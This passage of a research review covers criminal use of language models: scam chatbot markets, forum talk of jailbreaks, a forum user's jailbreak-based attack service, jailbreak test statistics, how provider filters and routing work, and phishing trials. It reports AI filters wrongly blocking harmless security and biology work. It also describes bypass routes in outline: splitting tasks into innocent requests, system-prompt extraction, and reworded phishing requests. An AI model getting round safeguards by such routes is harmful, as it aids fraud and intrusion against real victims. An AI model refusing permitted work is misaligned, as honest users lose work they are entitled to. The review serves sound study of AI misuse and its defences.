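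In June 2026, BI.ZONE reported subscriptions from $6 to $990 a month, and Rapid7 wrote that professional-grade systems could cost thousands of dollars. Rapid7 treats all such prices as rough indications, because sellers cheat, rebrand and disappear. The top price has risen since 2023, but it's hard to infer a trend because the products differ and an advertised price doesn't show that anyone paid it.

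Lin and colleagues identified two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT's seller used, and found 84 incoming payments worth $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. That was good money for a small operation, but 84 payments are well short of the 200 customers the seller claimed. The seller may have had other addresses or exaggerated.

Some buyers paid and received nothing. The sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT promised on their websites to email access automatically once a payment cleared. Lin and colleagues paid for all three and never received access. Other WormGPT buyers made the same complaint, and forum users accused the sellers of FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD of running scams. A DarkBERT seller turned the researchers away after they asked what it could do.

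The products that did arrive varied a lot. Lin and colleagues gave each one the same 31 malicious requests three times and checked automatically whether the code compiled, whether the emails were readable and whether security software caught the results. DarkGPT and EscapeGPT did well at writing malicious code that compiled and got past VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. This is a fairly weak test, since code can compile and still fail to do what its author wanted.

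BI.ZONE tested the most popular uncensored models in 2026, and none of them produced a ready-to-use tool. The best scripts were well designed, but critical parts were broken or only partly worked. Oleg Skulkin, BI.ZONE's head of threat intelligence, concluded that these models could speed up an experienced attacker's routine work but could not make up for a novice's lack of expertise. BI.ZONE sells security services, so it had little commercial reason to understate the models' abilities.

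### What forum users say about jailbreaks

The most thorough reading of forum posts comes from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, which keeps an archive of more than 100 million posts and chat messages. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched the archive for AI-related words and found 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and 10 December 2025. They analysed 3,203 of these threads closely, and one of the researchers read more than 20,000 further discussions.

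The researchers chose some threads at random and others using a language model, which they had asked to look for people using AI to write code. The model's choices alone would have given a "wholly misleading" picture, because they overrepresented the fairly small number of discussions about coding. Any study that uses software to pick out interesting posts could be skewed in a similar way.

Until late 2024, sellers advertised new criminal chatbots on most of the major forums. Forum users asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking and showed off conversations in which a chatbot had discussed something illegal. They said very little about whether the products helped. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of beginners using them successfully, either to learn or to build working tools. People claiming to have developed one widely reported chatbot eventually described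 it as "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and said anyone could get the same or better results by jailbreaking ChatGPT directly.

From early 2024, discussion of jailbreaks for mainstream models largely replaced discussion of criminal chatbots. By the end of that year, forum users were complaining that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Some turned to open-weight models, where jailbreaks keep working because nobody updates the downloaded copy, but these models were slower and less capable.

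Hughes and colleagues take the complaints as evidence that safeguards do make misuse harder. This seems right for the ordinary criminals who post on open forums, since they have little reason to invent the difficulty and it matches what they did next. The complaints are weaker evidence about an expert who can develop a new jailbreak each week.

The researchers then extended the search to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads. The number of threads matching the search rose from about 2,600 a month to about 11,000, but this may overstate the growth in discussion of AI, because the search terms included everyday words such as "model" and "prompt" and the archive itself may have grown. In a sample of 575 threads, the main change the researchers saw was that criminals had adopted Claude for ordinary programming, as legitimate software companies had. Jailbreaking remained a major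 concern, and the methods had become more elaborate. Criminals were also defrauding each other more, mostly by pretending to resell access to Claude.

Criminals' growing reliance on Claude for programming is hard to reconcile with BI.ZONE's finding that code from jailbroken public models usually contains errors and fails to run. One possible explanation is that a model gives vaguer or less complete help when someone has to trick it. Another is that BI.ZONE was describing beginners' results, since it also found that skilled people could assemble the fragments into working code.

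### The counts from 2026

Security companies have published much larger numbers. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts over 22 million posts about criminal uses of AI in six months. BI.ZONE's *Threat Zone 2026* (2026) draws on a far smaller set of posts from forums and Telegram channels that mention AI models and tools. In *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, Stevens surveys a year of jailbreak activity for the security company Bitsight but gives no total. The *Flash Report* from ZeroFox, which also monitors criminal forums, covers the days around the release of Claude Fable 5.

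| Source | Period | What it covers | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashpoint | January to June 2026 | Posts discussing or advertising AI for any criminal purpose | Over 22 million posts |
| BI.ZONE | Published June 2026 | More than 7,400 posts mentioning AI | Over 77% about getting round restrictions, 22% about uncensored models, about 1% about using AI throughout an attack |
| Stevens | July 2025 to July 2026 | Jailbreak activity on forums, Telegram, code-sharing sites and in private messages | A shift from single prompts to repeatable, partly automated methods |
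| ZeroFox | June 2026 | Claimed jailbreaks of new models | One claimed bypass of Fable 5, and no Telegram offers for it |

Flashpoint's count has the broadest definition. It covers fraud, fake identity documents and deepfakes as well as hacking, and a post can qualify without mentioning a jailbreak. Flashpoint's guide *AI and Threat Intelligence*, online by August 2025, had earlier reported 2.6 million AI-related posts over five months. The monthly average rose sevenfold between the two counts, from about 520,000 to 3.7 million. This doesn't establish sevenfold growth in the threat, or even in interest, because the two counts may have used different definitions and sources.

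Repetition also makes the total harder to interpret. Flashpoint describes "high-density spamming" on Telegram and the other sites where sellers advertise. If a seller posts the same advertisement in a thousand channels, a count of posts may include it a thousand times. Old material also keeps circulating, and Bitsight found a forum post still offering a free ChatGPT jailbreak from 2023. Even without spam, a few users write much of the content. Sundriyal and colleagues found that 8.8% of users on Dread wrote 48.4% of the content.

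BI.ZONE's 77% is a share of AI-related posts, so it doesn't measure how many criminals are interested in AI. It does show that those who post about AI mostly want to get past the safeguards on public models, which suggests that the safeguards hinder them. BI.ZONE also reports that AI-powered attacks came up only in isolated posts before 2025. But Lin et al. and the Cambridge researchers had found plenty of criminal chatbots on sale by then, so how new the subject looks can depend on which forums a company chooses.

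News drives much of the discussion on these forums. BI.ZONE saw a spike in jailbreak discussion in December 2025 and January 2026, and attributed it to new models from xAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes forum members discussing Claude Mythos Preview at length in April 2026, although Anthropic had withheld it from the public and hardly any of them could have tried it. Hughes and colleagues found that forum discussion of voice cloning and deepfaked video in scams was mostly about reports in the security press. Security companies that count such posts may therefore be measuring the effect of their own publicity.

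On 10 June 2026, a day after Fable 5's release, a Russian-speaking forum user claimed to have extracted the model's system prompt, the hidden instructions that a provider gives a model before the user types anything. The user claimed that weaknesses in these instructions could be used to bypass the model's limits on security topics, and shared a demonstration and the jailbreak itself. This material gives the claim some support, but ZeroFox did not report testing it, and Fable 5's filters are separate from its system prompt. ZeroFox also found a Telegram user who claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model. It warns that it cannot always verify such information independently.

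The most careful accounts from security companies don't rely on post counts. Ciancaglini and Sancho describe a market that has settled around a few lasting sellers, and they predict that criminal AI "won't explode in 2026, but it will get better". Rapid7 thinks that demand is real but that the market is volatile and full of hype, and it calls some of the cheaper products "scam-of-the-month" services. Both companies sell security products, so a more alarming account would have served their interests. Their descriptions fit the Cambridge finding that talk of criminal chatbots has declined, since a market can lose most of its brands and still keep its serious sellers.

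### Trim's attack tool

The clearest case of someone turning a jailbreak into a product became public in July 2026. In *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, Maor (2026) tracked a Russian-speaking forum user called Trim for Cato Networks, a network security company. Trim's first post, on 13 March, explained six ways to get past the safeguards on Claude Opus. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) dates the post to 31 March. Trim claimed that one method worked 90% of the time and told readers where to buy unauthorised access to Claude for $4. Another user confirmed in a detailed technical reply that the methods worked.

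On 21 June, Trim returned with AI Pentest Checker, a service that scans a website for weaknesses and produces a report in under ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 works on the most serious flaws, and GLM-5, a cheaper model, writes the report on how to exploit them. Trim said Claude's instructions came from a leaked Fable 5 system prompt. The service also includes 14 conventional scanning tools.

There is little evidence for Maor's claims that the platform is "commercially deployed" and a blueprint for other criminals. Trim offered free access to the first fifty testers and was still looking for partners who could help make money from it. Maor names no paying customer and no victim. The claims about speed and success come from Trim, who had an obvious reason to exaggerate. Honest security testers also scan websites, often with the same conventional tools, so it isn't clear how much the jailbroken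 model adds.

Maor also overstates the importance of the leaked system prompt, which he describes as the main source of Fable 5's absolute prohibitions. Knowing the written instructions may help an attacker get around them, but it doesn't remove Anthropic's other safeguards.

Still, Trim's platform fits the NCSC's 2025 forecast that skilled criminals would offer jailbreaking as a service. Trim went from a tutorial to a working service in about three months. Sophos has seen a similar division of labour emerging. Since January 2026, established recruiters on criminal forums have been advertising for people skilled at writing instructions for AI models.

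### People who do not post

Forum evidence probably leaves out some of the most dangerous users. A skilled attacker with a reliable jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret, since the provider may block it once it becomes public. Bitsight's *From Jailbreaks to Agentic Attacks* lists private prompts among the things attackers increasingly want. Sophos also suggests some attackers may be exploring AI without joining the forum discussions.

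Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) describes advanced developers who direct AI agents with detailed written specifications, while most forum users just type requests. Flashpoint reports that more criminals now run models on their own machines and so have less need to ask for help in public. If so, posts could become rarer as use increases, and Flashpoint's own total of 22 million would be a poor guide to how many people use these tools.

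Hughes and colleagues accept that the open forums they studied reveal little about closed groups. But they argue that useful criminal techniques usually spread, and that guides, tools and services based on them should then appear on the forums. In posts up to the end of 2025, they found no serious hacking tools for sale with a built-in language model. Trim's platform is the sort of product they were looking for, and BI.ZONE saw others on sale in 2026 that were advertised as automating a whole attack. Most of these were based on open-source security-testing tools. They could produce a step-by-step plan, but some of the steps didn't work, and the attack was likely to fail unless the operator knew how to continue it by hand.

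## How well safeguards hold up in tests

Criminals on forums complain that jailbreaks are hard to find and soon stop working. Researchers can check this directly by attacking a model and counting how often the attacks succeed.

In a jailbreak test, a person or another AI model tries to get the tested model to comply with a set of forbidden requests, within a limited number of tries or hours. A human or automated judge decides which answers count as real help. The attack success rate is the share of requests (or, in some studies, of tries) that the judge counts as successes.

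*Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* reports Unit 42's manual tests of 17 popular chatbots and similar tools, which ran up to November 2024. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products for AI. For each goal, such as getting malware, the team wrote five prompts for each of eight types of jailbreak and sent each prompt to every product five times. At least one jailbreak worked on every product. Single-message jailbreaks produced malware in 28.3% of tries, and jailbreaks that built up over several messages in 54.6%.

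Both averages are poor guides to how often a real attacker would succeed. The single-message average covers six types of jailbreak, including an old role-playing trick that by then worked less than 10% of the time. The best type produced malware in 73.9% of tries, and an attacker who knew that would have used only that type. The multi-message average covers only two types, which the team picked because they were the most effective, so the gap between the averages probably overstates the advantage of a longer conversation.

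### Repeated tries and account bans

An attacker who fails can try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 2% and k = 100, P is about 87%.

Repeated tries are often not independent, though, so the average success rate doesn't show how much an attacker gains by retrying. If every request has a 2% chance of working on each try, an attacker who keeps repeating one will probably succeed eventually. If two requests in a hundred always work and the other 98 never do, the average is still 2%, but trying a request a hundred times is no more effective than trying it once.

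In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small open-weight model from 2023, a hundred times each without any jailbreak. None of these requests had succeeded in their single-try test, as judged by an automated system that scores how specific and convincing an answer is. After a hundred tries, half had succeeded at least once.

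Larger models show a similar pattern. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) had an AI model attack Claude models in up to three rounds, rewriting its requests as it went. Against both Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, just over half of the successes came in the first round. If the chance of success had been the same in each round, they would have been spread almost evenly. Some requests seem to be easy and others very hard, so extra tries add fewer successes than the formula predicts.

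Account bans limit k, the number of tries an attacker gets. Suppose each try has a 2% chance of success and each failure has a 10% chance of getting the account banned. The attacker then succeeds before losing the account only about 17% of the time, and needs about six accounts on average. The 10% is invented, but whatever the ban rate, the attacker's tries are limited by the number of accounts they can get. Those accounts may not cost much. At the $4 that Trim quoted for unauthorised access to Claude, six would cost $24.

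### Results since 2024

In May 2024 the body now called the UK AI Security Institute tried basic jailbreaks on four models, five times each, and got harmful answers in 90–100% of cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. Unit 42's much lower rates from six months later are for single tries. At its two malware rates, at least one of five independent tries would succeed 81% or 98% of the time, respectively. The two tests also used different products and requests, so they are hardly evidence that safeguards improved during 2024.

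The time experts need to find a universal jailbreak is a more useful measure than a success rate, because whoever finds one can reuse it. At the end of 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, institute researcher Davies (2025) put the times at ten minutes and seven hours. The institute still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

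The institute limited its finding of a 40-fold improvement to certain categories of malicious request and to the models with the strongest safeguards, so it can't be assumed to apply to hacking. Davies reported that jailbreaking a model for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies also gave times of about 30 minutes for some companies' latest models and five hours for others. Resistance depended on how much work a company had put into safeguarding a particular subject, which in 2025 was mostly biology. A model's capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

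The number of expert hours needed to find a jailbreak may also be becoming a less meaningful measure of a safeguard's strength. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When software does the searching, attackers are limited by their computing power and the number of accounts they have.

In 2026 Anthropic put the same kind of effort into cybersecurity. Before it released Fable 5 in June, outside bug hunters spent over 1,000 hours on the model's filters without finding a universal jailbreak, although Anthropic disclosed that the UK institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, describes further tests by contractors. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests trying to get the model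 to reproduce attacks on publicly known flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and got no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could have used as a weapon. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information on two, both dual-use.

Seventy-four hours without a success is weaker evidence than it sounds. If experts found universal jailbreaks at random, once every 25 hours on average, a team would find none in 74 hours about one time in twenty. The result makes it unlikely that an expert could find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 in a day's work, but it doesn't rule out finding one in a week or two. Bug-bounty hours are also hard to compare with the institute's hours because bounty hunters vary widely in skill.

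In September, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. On its draft scale, that means a jailbreak that is universal, easy to find and easy to turn into an attack, on a model that gives the attacker a lot of extra ability. A universal jailbreak that a skilled group spent months finding and then kept secret could fall short of that label and still be very useful to the group.

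OpenAI's own tests suggest the same, since Astra refused far more cyber jailbreaks than an earlier model. But the tests measure how often the model refuses, not how much effort it takes to get around its safeguards, so they don't show how OpenAI ranks against Anthropic.

Franco's study is the largest independent test of these models. Franco used an uncensored open-weight model as the attacker, which tried 7,826 harmful requests on subjects ranging from hate speech to hacking. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed that it was. The table covers the two types of attack that Franco ran on all three models: a search, in which the attacker kept rewriting its request, and a single persuasive rewording.

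| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, all subjects | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Success rate, cybersecurity | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |
| Attempts that drew any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Success rate among answered attempts, search | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Success rate among answered attempts, rewording | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Newer models are not always harder to jailbreak. Overall, jailbreaks succeeded three times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, though Franco used a newer attacking model in the later round, which may explain part of the difference. Safeguards held up much better against hacking requests. In about 1,450 cybersecurity attempts on each model, Opus 4.8 gave 134 harmful answers, Fable 5.1 gave 17 and Fable 5 gave four. Fixed disguises, such as encoding the request, now almost never work. Franco tried them only on Opus 4.8 and Fable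 5, and they succeeded 97 times in nearly 94,000 tries.

Much of Fable 5's apparent strength comes from giving no answer at all, which it did on 44% of attempts (third row of the table). When it did answer, the search worked about as often as on Opus 4.8. Giving no answer doesn't help criminals, but it makes the model less useful to honest users. Franco's tests left out the providers' output filters and account monitoring, which would lower the success rates in practice.

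### How the current filters work

Fable 5.1 checks for hacking in two stages. A small detector monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then checks the flagged conversations, and the two results together determine whether to block. Anthropic trained this second model on examples of forbidden exchanges and on attacks generated by its automated testers, with extra weight on long, multi-step AI agent tasks.

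When Fable 5.1's filters block a request, most interfaces return an answer from the older Opus 4.8 instead. In Anthropic's standard hacking tests, the filters triggered so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gives attackers no uplift over the older model. Without the filters, it would help them much more than Opus 4.8 does. Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser restrictions, wrote complete exploits in 245 of 250 trials on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, with some of the browser's other defences absent. Opus 5, a less capable model, did so in 131.

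Routing sends an attacker blocked from Fable to Opus 4.8, a weaker model but by far the easiest of the three to jailbreak for hacking in Franco's tests. Trim's attack tool used Opus 4.8 for its most serious work. Routing therefore protects people only to the extent that Opus 4.8 is not very dangerous itself, which depends on what else attackers can get.

Anthropic excludes fraud and scams from its cybersecurity filters, including social engineering that involves no malware. It blocks some of the excluded subjects with other filters and regards others as harmless. Strong results in hacking tests are therefore little evidence of whether a criminal could get the same model to write a fraudulent email.

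Attacks that split a task into innocent-looking requests are harder to stop. Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1. In one, the model found and fixed a flaw, which Anthropic's policy allows. In the other ten, the testers never told the model the target or their goal, and asked only for things like worked examples, explanations and small utilities. Four of these ten attempts produced a working exploit, but only after the testers brought in a second, less capable model that supplied the critical parts. No single request broke the rules, so a filter that checks one conversation at a time has little to detect. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including business customers' data, partly so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests.

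Verified access avoids some of this guesswork by checking the customer instead of the request. Anthropic blocks most penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission) on Fable, but security organisations can apply for looser restrictions through its Cyber Verification Program. Approved users got looser restrictions on Opus 5 in September. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company had expanded the programme, and organisations doing beneficial security work could apply for Mythos itself. Anthropic also sells a scanner that uses Mythos 5.1 to find flaws in a customer's code, so business customers can benefit from the model without direct access to it. However, verification makes an approved account more valuable to a thief, because whoever takes it over gets the looser restrictions.

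### What the filters cost honest users

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Some of those blocks were correct, so the share of sessions with a wrongful block was lower still. But this is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about security, and wrongful blocks mostly affect those who do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, this happened with every question.

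The filters seem to block far more harmless requests than the model itself refuses. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without the extra filters on sensitive but harmless questions in 16 policy areas. The model refused 0.34% of them on the company's chat site and none through the plain developer interface.

Tightening a filter to stop a jailbreak can also make it flag more harmless requests. The improved filter that Anthropic trained in June stopped the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time, but Anthropic acknowledged that it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. By September the company had loosened the restrictions. Fable 5.1 lets anyone look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, which attackers more often work from. It blocks much less defensive coding than Fable 5 did at launch,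 though still more than Opus 5.

Anthropic also loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards. The model originally passed most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut biology blocks by about 85% in August. Presumably it had come to see most of them as unnecessary. A test that counts only successful jailbreaks would have rated the stricter version as better, so a jailbreak success rate means little without the rate of wrongful refusals.

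### Why the numbers disagree

A jailbreak's measured success rate can depend heavily on the judge used to score it. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight types of jailbreak on three small open-weight models and scored them in different ways. One type translated the request into a language that was rare in the model's training data. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases gave this method a 96.0% success rate, the highest of the eight. The judge that scored how specific and convincing the answers were gave it 2.7%, the lowest. When the researchers read 50 of the answers from one model, they found that 31 just translated the request back into English, which was neither a refusal nor any help.

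Better judges still make many mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common automated judges with human verdicts on the same answers. The best judge agreed with the humans on 92.3% of one set, though its creators had also built that set, and on 95.2% of the other. The second set was harder because it left out plain refusals. On that set, the humans rated as failures about 35% of the answers that another popular judge had counted as successes. Such mistakes inflate the measured success rate, and they matter most when real successes are rare.

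Even the most capable models disagree about which answers are harmful. Franco gave five of them, from five rival companies, the same 6,840 answers that an initial check had flagged as harmful. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%. With four of the five votes required, Fable 5.1 ranked as the easiest model to jailbreak, but Opus 4.8 would have if one vote had been enough.

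Judges can also miss responses that give real help. In Franco's spot checks, about a fifth of the confirmed successes began with something like a refusal but then supplied the forbidden material, for example as a list of tactics to watch out for. Anyone who read only the first lines would have scored these as failures.

Providers tend to define jailbreaks more narrowly than researchers do. When Anthropic disputed the claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 in June, it told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must give meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack. This definition suits the company because it makes jailbreaks rarer, but it is also closer to what a victim would care about.

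Differences in the number of tries allowed also distort comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues tested two methods on one model and found that the first succeeded on 64% of requests and the second on 32%. They then limited each method to five answers per request, which meant fewer for the first and more for the second. The first method's success rate fell to 16% and the second's rose to 66%, so the ranking reversed although the model had not changed. The first method also lost most of its starting points, so the number of tries was not the only difference. Papers also count successes differently. Some count every try separately, while others count a request as a success if any try works. A rise or fall in success rates across different papers is therefore not evidence of a trend.

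### What a successful jailbreak is worth

Most judges read an answer without testing it, so they can miss broken code and can't show how much jailbreaking worsens a model's answers. Measuring this would require giving the same tasks to the jailbroken model and to a version with no safeguards. Unit 42, Franco and Nguyen and colleagues did not make this comparison, so their success rates count a poor answer the same as an excellent one.

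One Anthropic test puts an AI attacker in a sealed-off computer environment with a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files and sending the key to the attacker, and lets it call on the protected model up to 400 times. Software checks whether the attack worked. Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5. Many of the tasks are simple, and as of June Anthropic had not seen a jailbreak succeed on more complex and realistic ones.

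The Trajectory Labs results also suggest that a jailbroken model can be much less useful than an unguarded one. The testers had to work out the plan, disguise each piece and use another model to assemble the parts. Much of that is the expert work an attacker would want Fable 5.1 to do. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results by themselves. It doesn't report testing this, and outsiders would struggle to test it because they need approval to get the unguarded model.

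Testers can establish that a bypass is possible and roughly how many hours it takes an expert, but not how often criminals succeed. The success rates in tests come from deliberate attacks, and most people who use Claude are not attacking it. This weakens Franco's argument that, with millions of interactions a day, even a low success rate means "a steady, reproducible stream of harmful outputs". At Fable 5.1's success rate of 1.17% for cybersecurity, a thousand criminal attempts a day would produce about 12 harmful answers, and ten attempts a day would produce about one every nine days. The rate for criminals may differ from the rate in tests, because they choose their own requests, share methods that work and lose accounts. Only the providers see enough traffic to estimate how many attempts there are.

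## Experiments on mass-produced phishing and on help for unskilled attackers

To find out whether a model's answers would help a criminal, researchers have to test them in use. Phishing is the easiest use to test, because researchers can send the emails and count the clicks. It is also relevant to Callie Guenther's 2023 concern about content produced "with little oversight", since a model can write ten thousand emails as easily as one.

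### Who clicked

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested spear phishing, or phishing tailored to its target. They recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, who expected marketing emails and didn't know the study was about phishing, and randomly assigned them to four groups. In the group that received an ordinary scam email, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% in the group that received an email written by human experts. For the third group, a program searched the web for each person, wrote a profile and composed a personal email, and 54% clicked. For the fourth, a human could correct the program's work, and 56% clicked.

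The researchers concluded that AI now performed on par with human experts, but the matching percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. Each group had about 25 people, so a measured 54% is compatible with a true rate from roughly 35% to 70%. The trial also compared AI emails tailored to each recipient with one good general email about research jobs, which the experts sent to their whole group. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figures in a journal, but it describes the same experiment, so it isn't a second confirmation.

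Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, compared generic and personalised phishing emails written by people and by models, in a trial with 7,741 people at a university. Generic emails got clicks from 3.9% of recipients, emails personalised by a model from 10.0%, and emails personalised by a person from 24.2%. The rate for generic emails was similar whether a person or a model wrote them. In this trial, fluent writing alone gained the attacker almost nothing, but adding personal details raised the click rate substantially, especially when a person did it.

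The researchers in that trial ran modest models on their own machines. *AI Goes Phishing*, from the lead author's research institute, BIFOLD, argues that the true effect is probably larger, because better models exist and the recipients had security training and advance notice of a study. That seems reasonable, but the researchers counted only 3,310 people with public information to draw on, so an attacker could not have personalised most of the emails in this way.

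*Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, by Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024), supports the point about fluency. They gave GPT-4 and a communications professional the same instructions, then sent the resulting emails to 9,129 employees of a large American university as if from colleagues. The model's emails did about as well overall as the professional's, and better in one of three scenarios, an offer of glasses for an upcoming solar eclipse.

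Click rates from different trials are hard to compare because they depend heavily on the story in the email. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) cites a 2017 experiment on 7,225 undergraduates in which 37.3% of recipients clicked when the email contained a threat about course registration, compared with an average of 13.3% across all the emails. Changing the story raised the click rate about as much as AI personalisation did in Czybik and colleagues' trial. The difference between a 54% click rate in one study and 10% in another may therefore have little to do with the models.

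In the later trial with older adults, Heiding and Lermen (2025), *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers in California, and 12 people (11%) clicked a link. The trial had no comparison group, so an ordinary scam email might have done just as well. The paper describes the 12 as "compromised", but they had only clicked a link to a page explaining the study. Emails from Meta's model got eight of the clicks, and emails from DeepSeek's model got none. However, the researchers sent only 40 DeepSeek emails, and at the overall click rate of about 4.5% per email, 40 emails would get no clicks by chance about one time in six.

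| Trial | People | Compared with | Result | How the researchers got the emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bethany and colleagues | 9,129 university employees | A communications professional | About equal overall | Ordinary requests |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | 101, mostly around universities | An ordinary scam email and an expert's email | 12% ordinary, 54% expert, 54% AI, 56% AI with human help | Innocent rewording |
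| Heiding and Lermen | 108 older adults | Nothing | 11% of people clicked | Jailbreaks, though at least one model needed none |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 people at a university | Generic emails and emails personalised by hand | 3.9% generic, 10.0% AI, 24.2% by hand | Open-weight models on their own machines |

Personal details can make a phishing email more persuasive, but they can also backfire. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers AI-written phishing emails with up to four levels of detail about their jobs. The workers knew the emails were fake and said what they would do with each. Every extra level raised the odds that they said they would open the link by 28%, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. But wrong or vague details made people suspicious.

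Models invent many of the details in personalised phishing emails. For *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) generated about 18,000 emails from the Instagram posts of 200 people. The emails typically mentioned between 17 and 50 names, places and organisations, of which only one or two came from the target's own posts. Human raters still found them less suspicious than real phishing messages. However, the researchers didn't send any of the emails, and the raters weren't the targets, so they couldn't tell if an email mentioned a colleague who didn't exist.

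### How little a refusal matters here

Most models refused when Heiding and colleagues asked openly for phishing emails, but they usually complied after a slight rewording made the request sound ordinary. Such rewording barely counts as a jailbreak. The researchers point out that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intent. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) had warned that this resemblance would make safeguards hard to build. A provider that blocked every such email would also block job offers and meeting invitations.

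Bethany and colleagues asked GPT-4 for things like an urgent email from a supervisor about professional development. They never mentioned phishing, so there was nothing for it to refuse. Heiding and Lermen told Meta's model that the goal was to scam people for money, and it still wrote the email. In their tests of six models, Claude and GPT-5 helped least often. Each of the other four complied at least 70% of the time with at least one of the four types of request.

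Stronger refusals would therefore stop some of these requests, mainly the blunt ones. They would not have prevented Czybik and colleagues' emails, because the researchers used their models without going through a provider.

### A break-even example

Cheap text matters because it changes how often an attack has to succeed. The numbers in this example are illustrative. If a successful attack yields *V* dollars and each message costs *c*, the attacker breaks even at a success rate of

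r = c / V

If *V* is $2,000, messages that cost $10 each in labour have to succeed once in 200 attempts to break even, compared with once in 40,000 for messages that cost $0.05 each.

Those costs are realistic. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research one target and write the message by hand, which costs about $3 at the Russian wage they used and $20 at the American one. Their program did the same work for about four cents, and Czybik and colleagues' program did it for about three. Refusals hardly affect whether phishing is profitable. If a model refused nine requests in ten, and each refusal still cost five cents, a finished message would cost 50 cents and would have to succeed once in 4,000 attempts to break even. Losing an account could hurt an attacker much more than the refusals do.

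The 200-fold saving applies only to messages that someone would otherwise have tailored by hand. A criminal who sends one text to a million people already pays almost nothing for writing. Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, but they count 15 minutes of labour for every generic email. This implies that generic phishing always loses money, which is an odd result for such a common crime. Under their middle assumptions, a generic email brings in about 37 cents on average and costs a cent to send, so someone who writes it once and sends it thousands of times should make a profit. Tailored AI emails would still earn more, but only about five times as much per email.

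### Delivery, replies and cashing out

The simple formula also leaves out the steps between writing a message and receiving the money. The first is delivery, which phishing trials tend to make easy. Bethany and colleagues let their emails bypass the university's filters, and Heiding and colleagues rewrote their control email until every email program they tested accepted it. At Bethany's university, the filters caught 18,693 real phishing attempts in 60 days while 934 got through, or about 5%. AI helps attackers against filters that look for known scam text, because every email can be different, but it doesn't give them a trustworthy sending address. Heiding and colleagues budgeted a dollar for a new domain after every hundred emails, since filters start to block domains that send too many.

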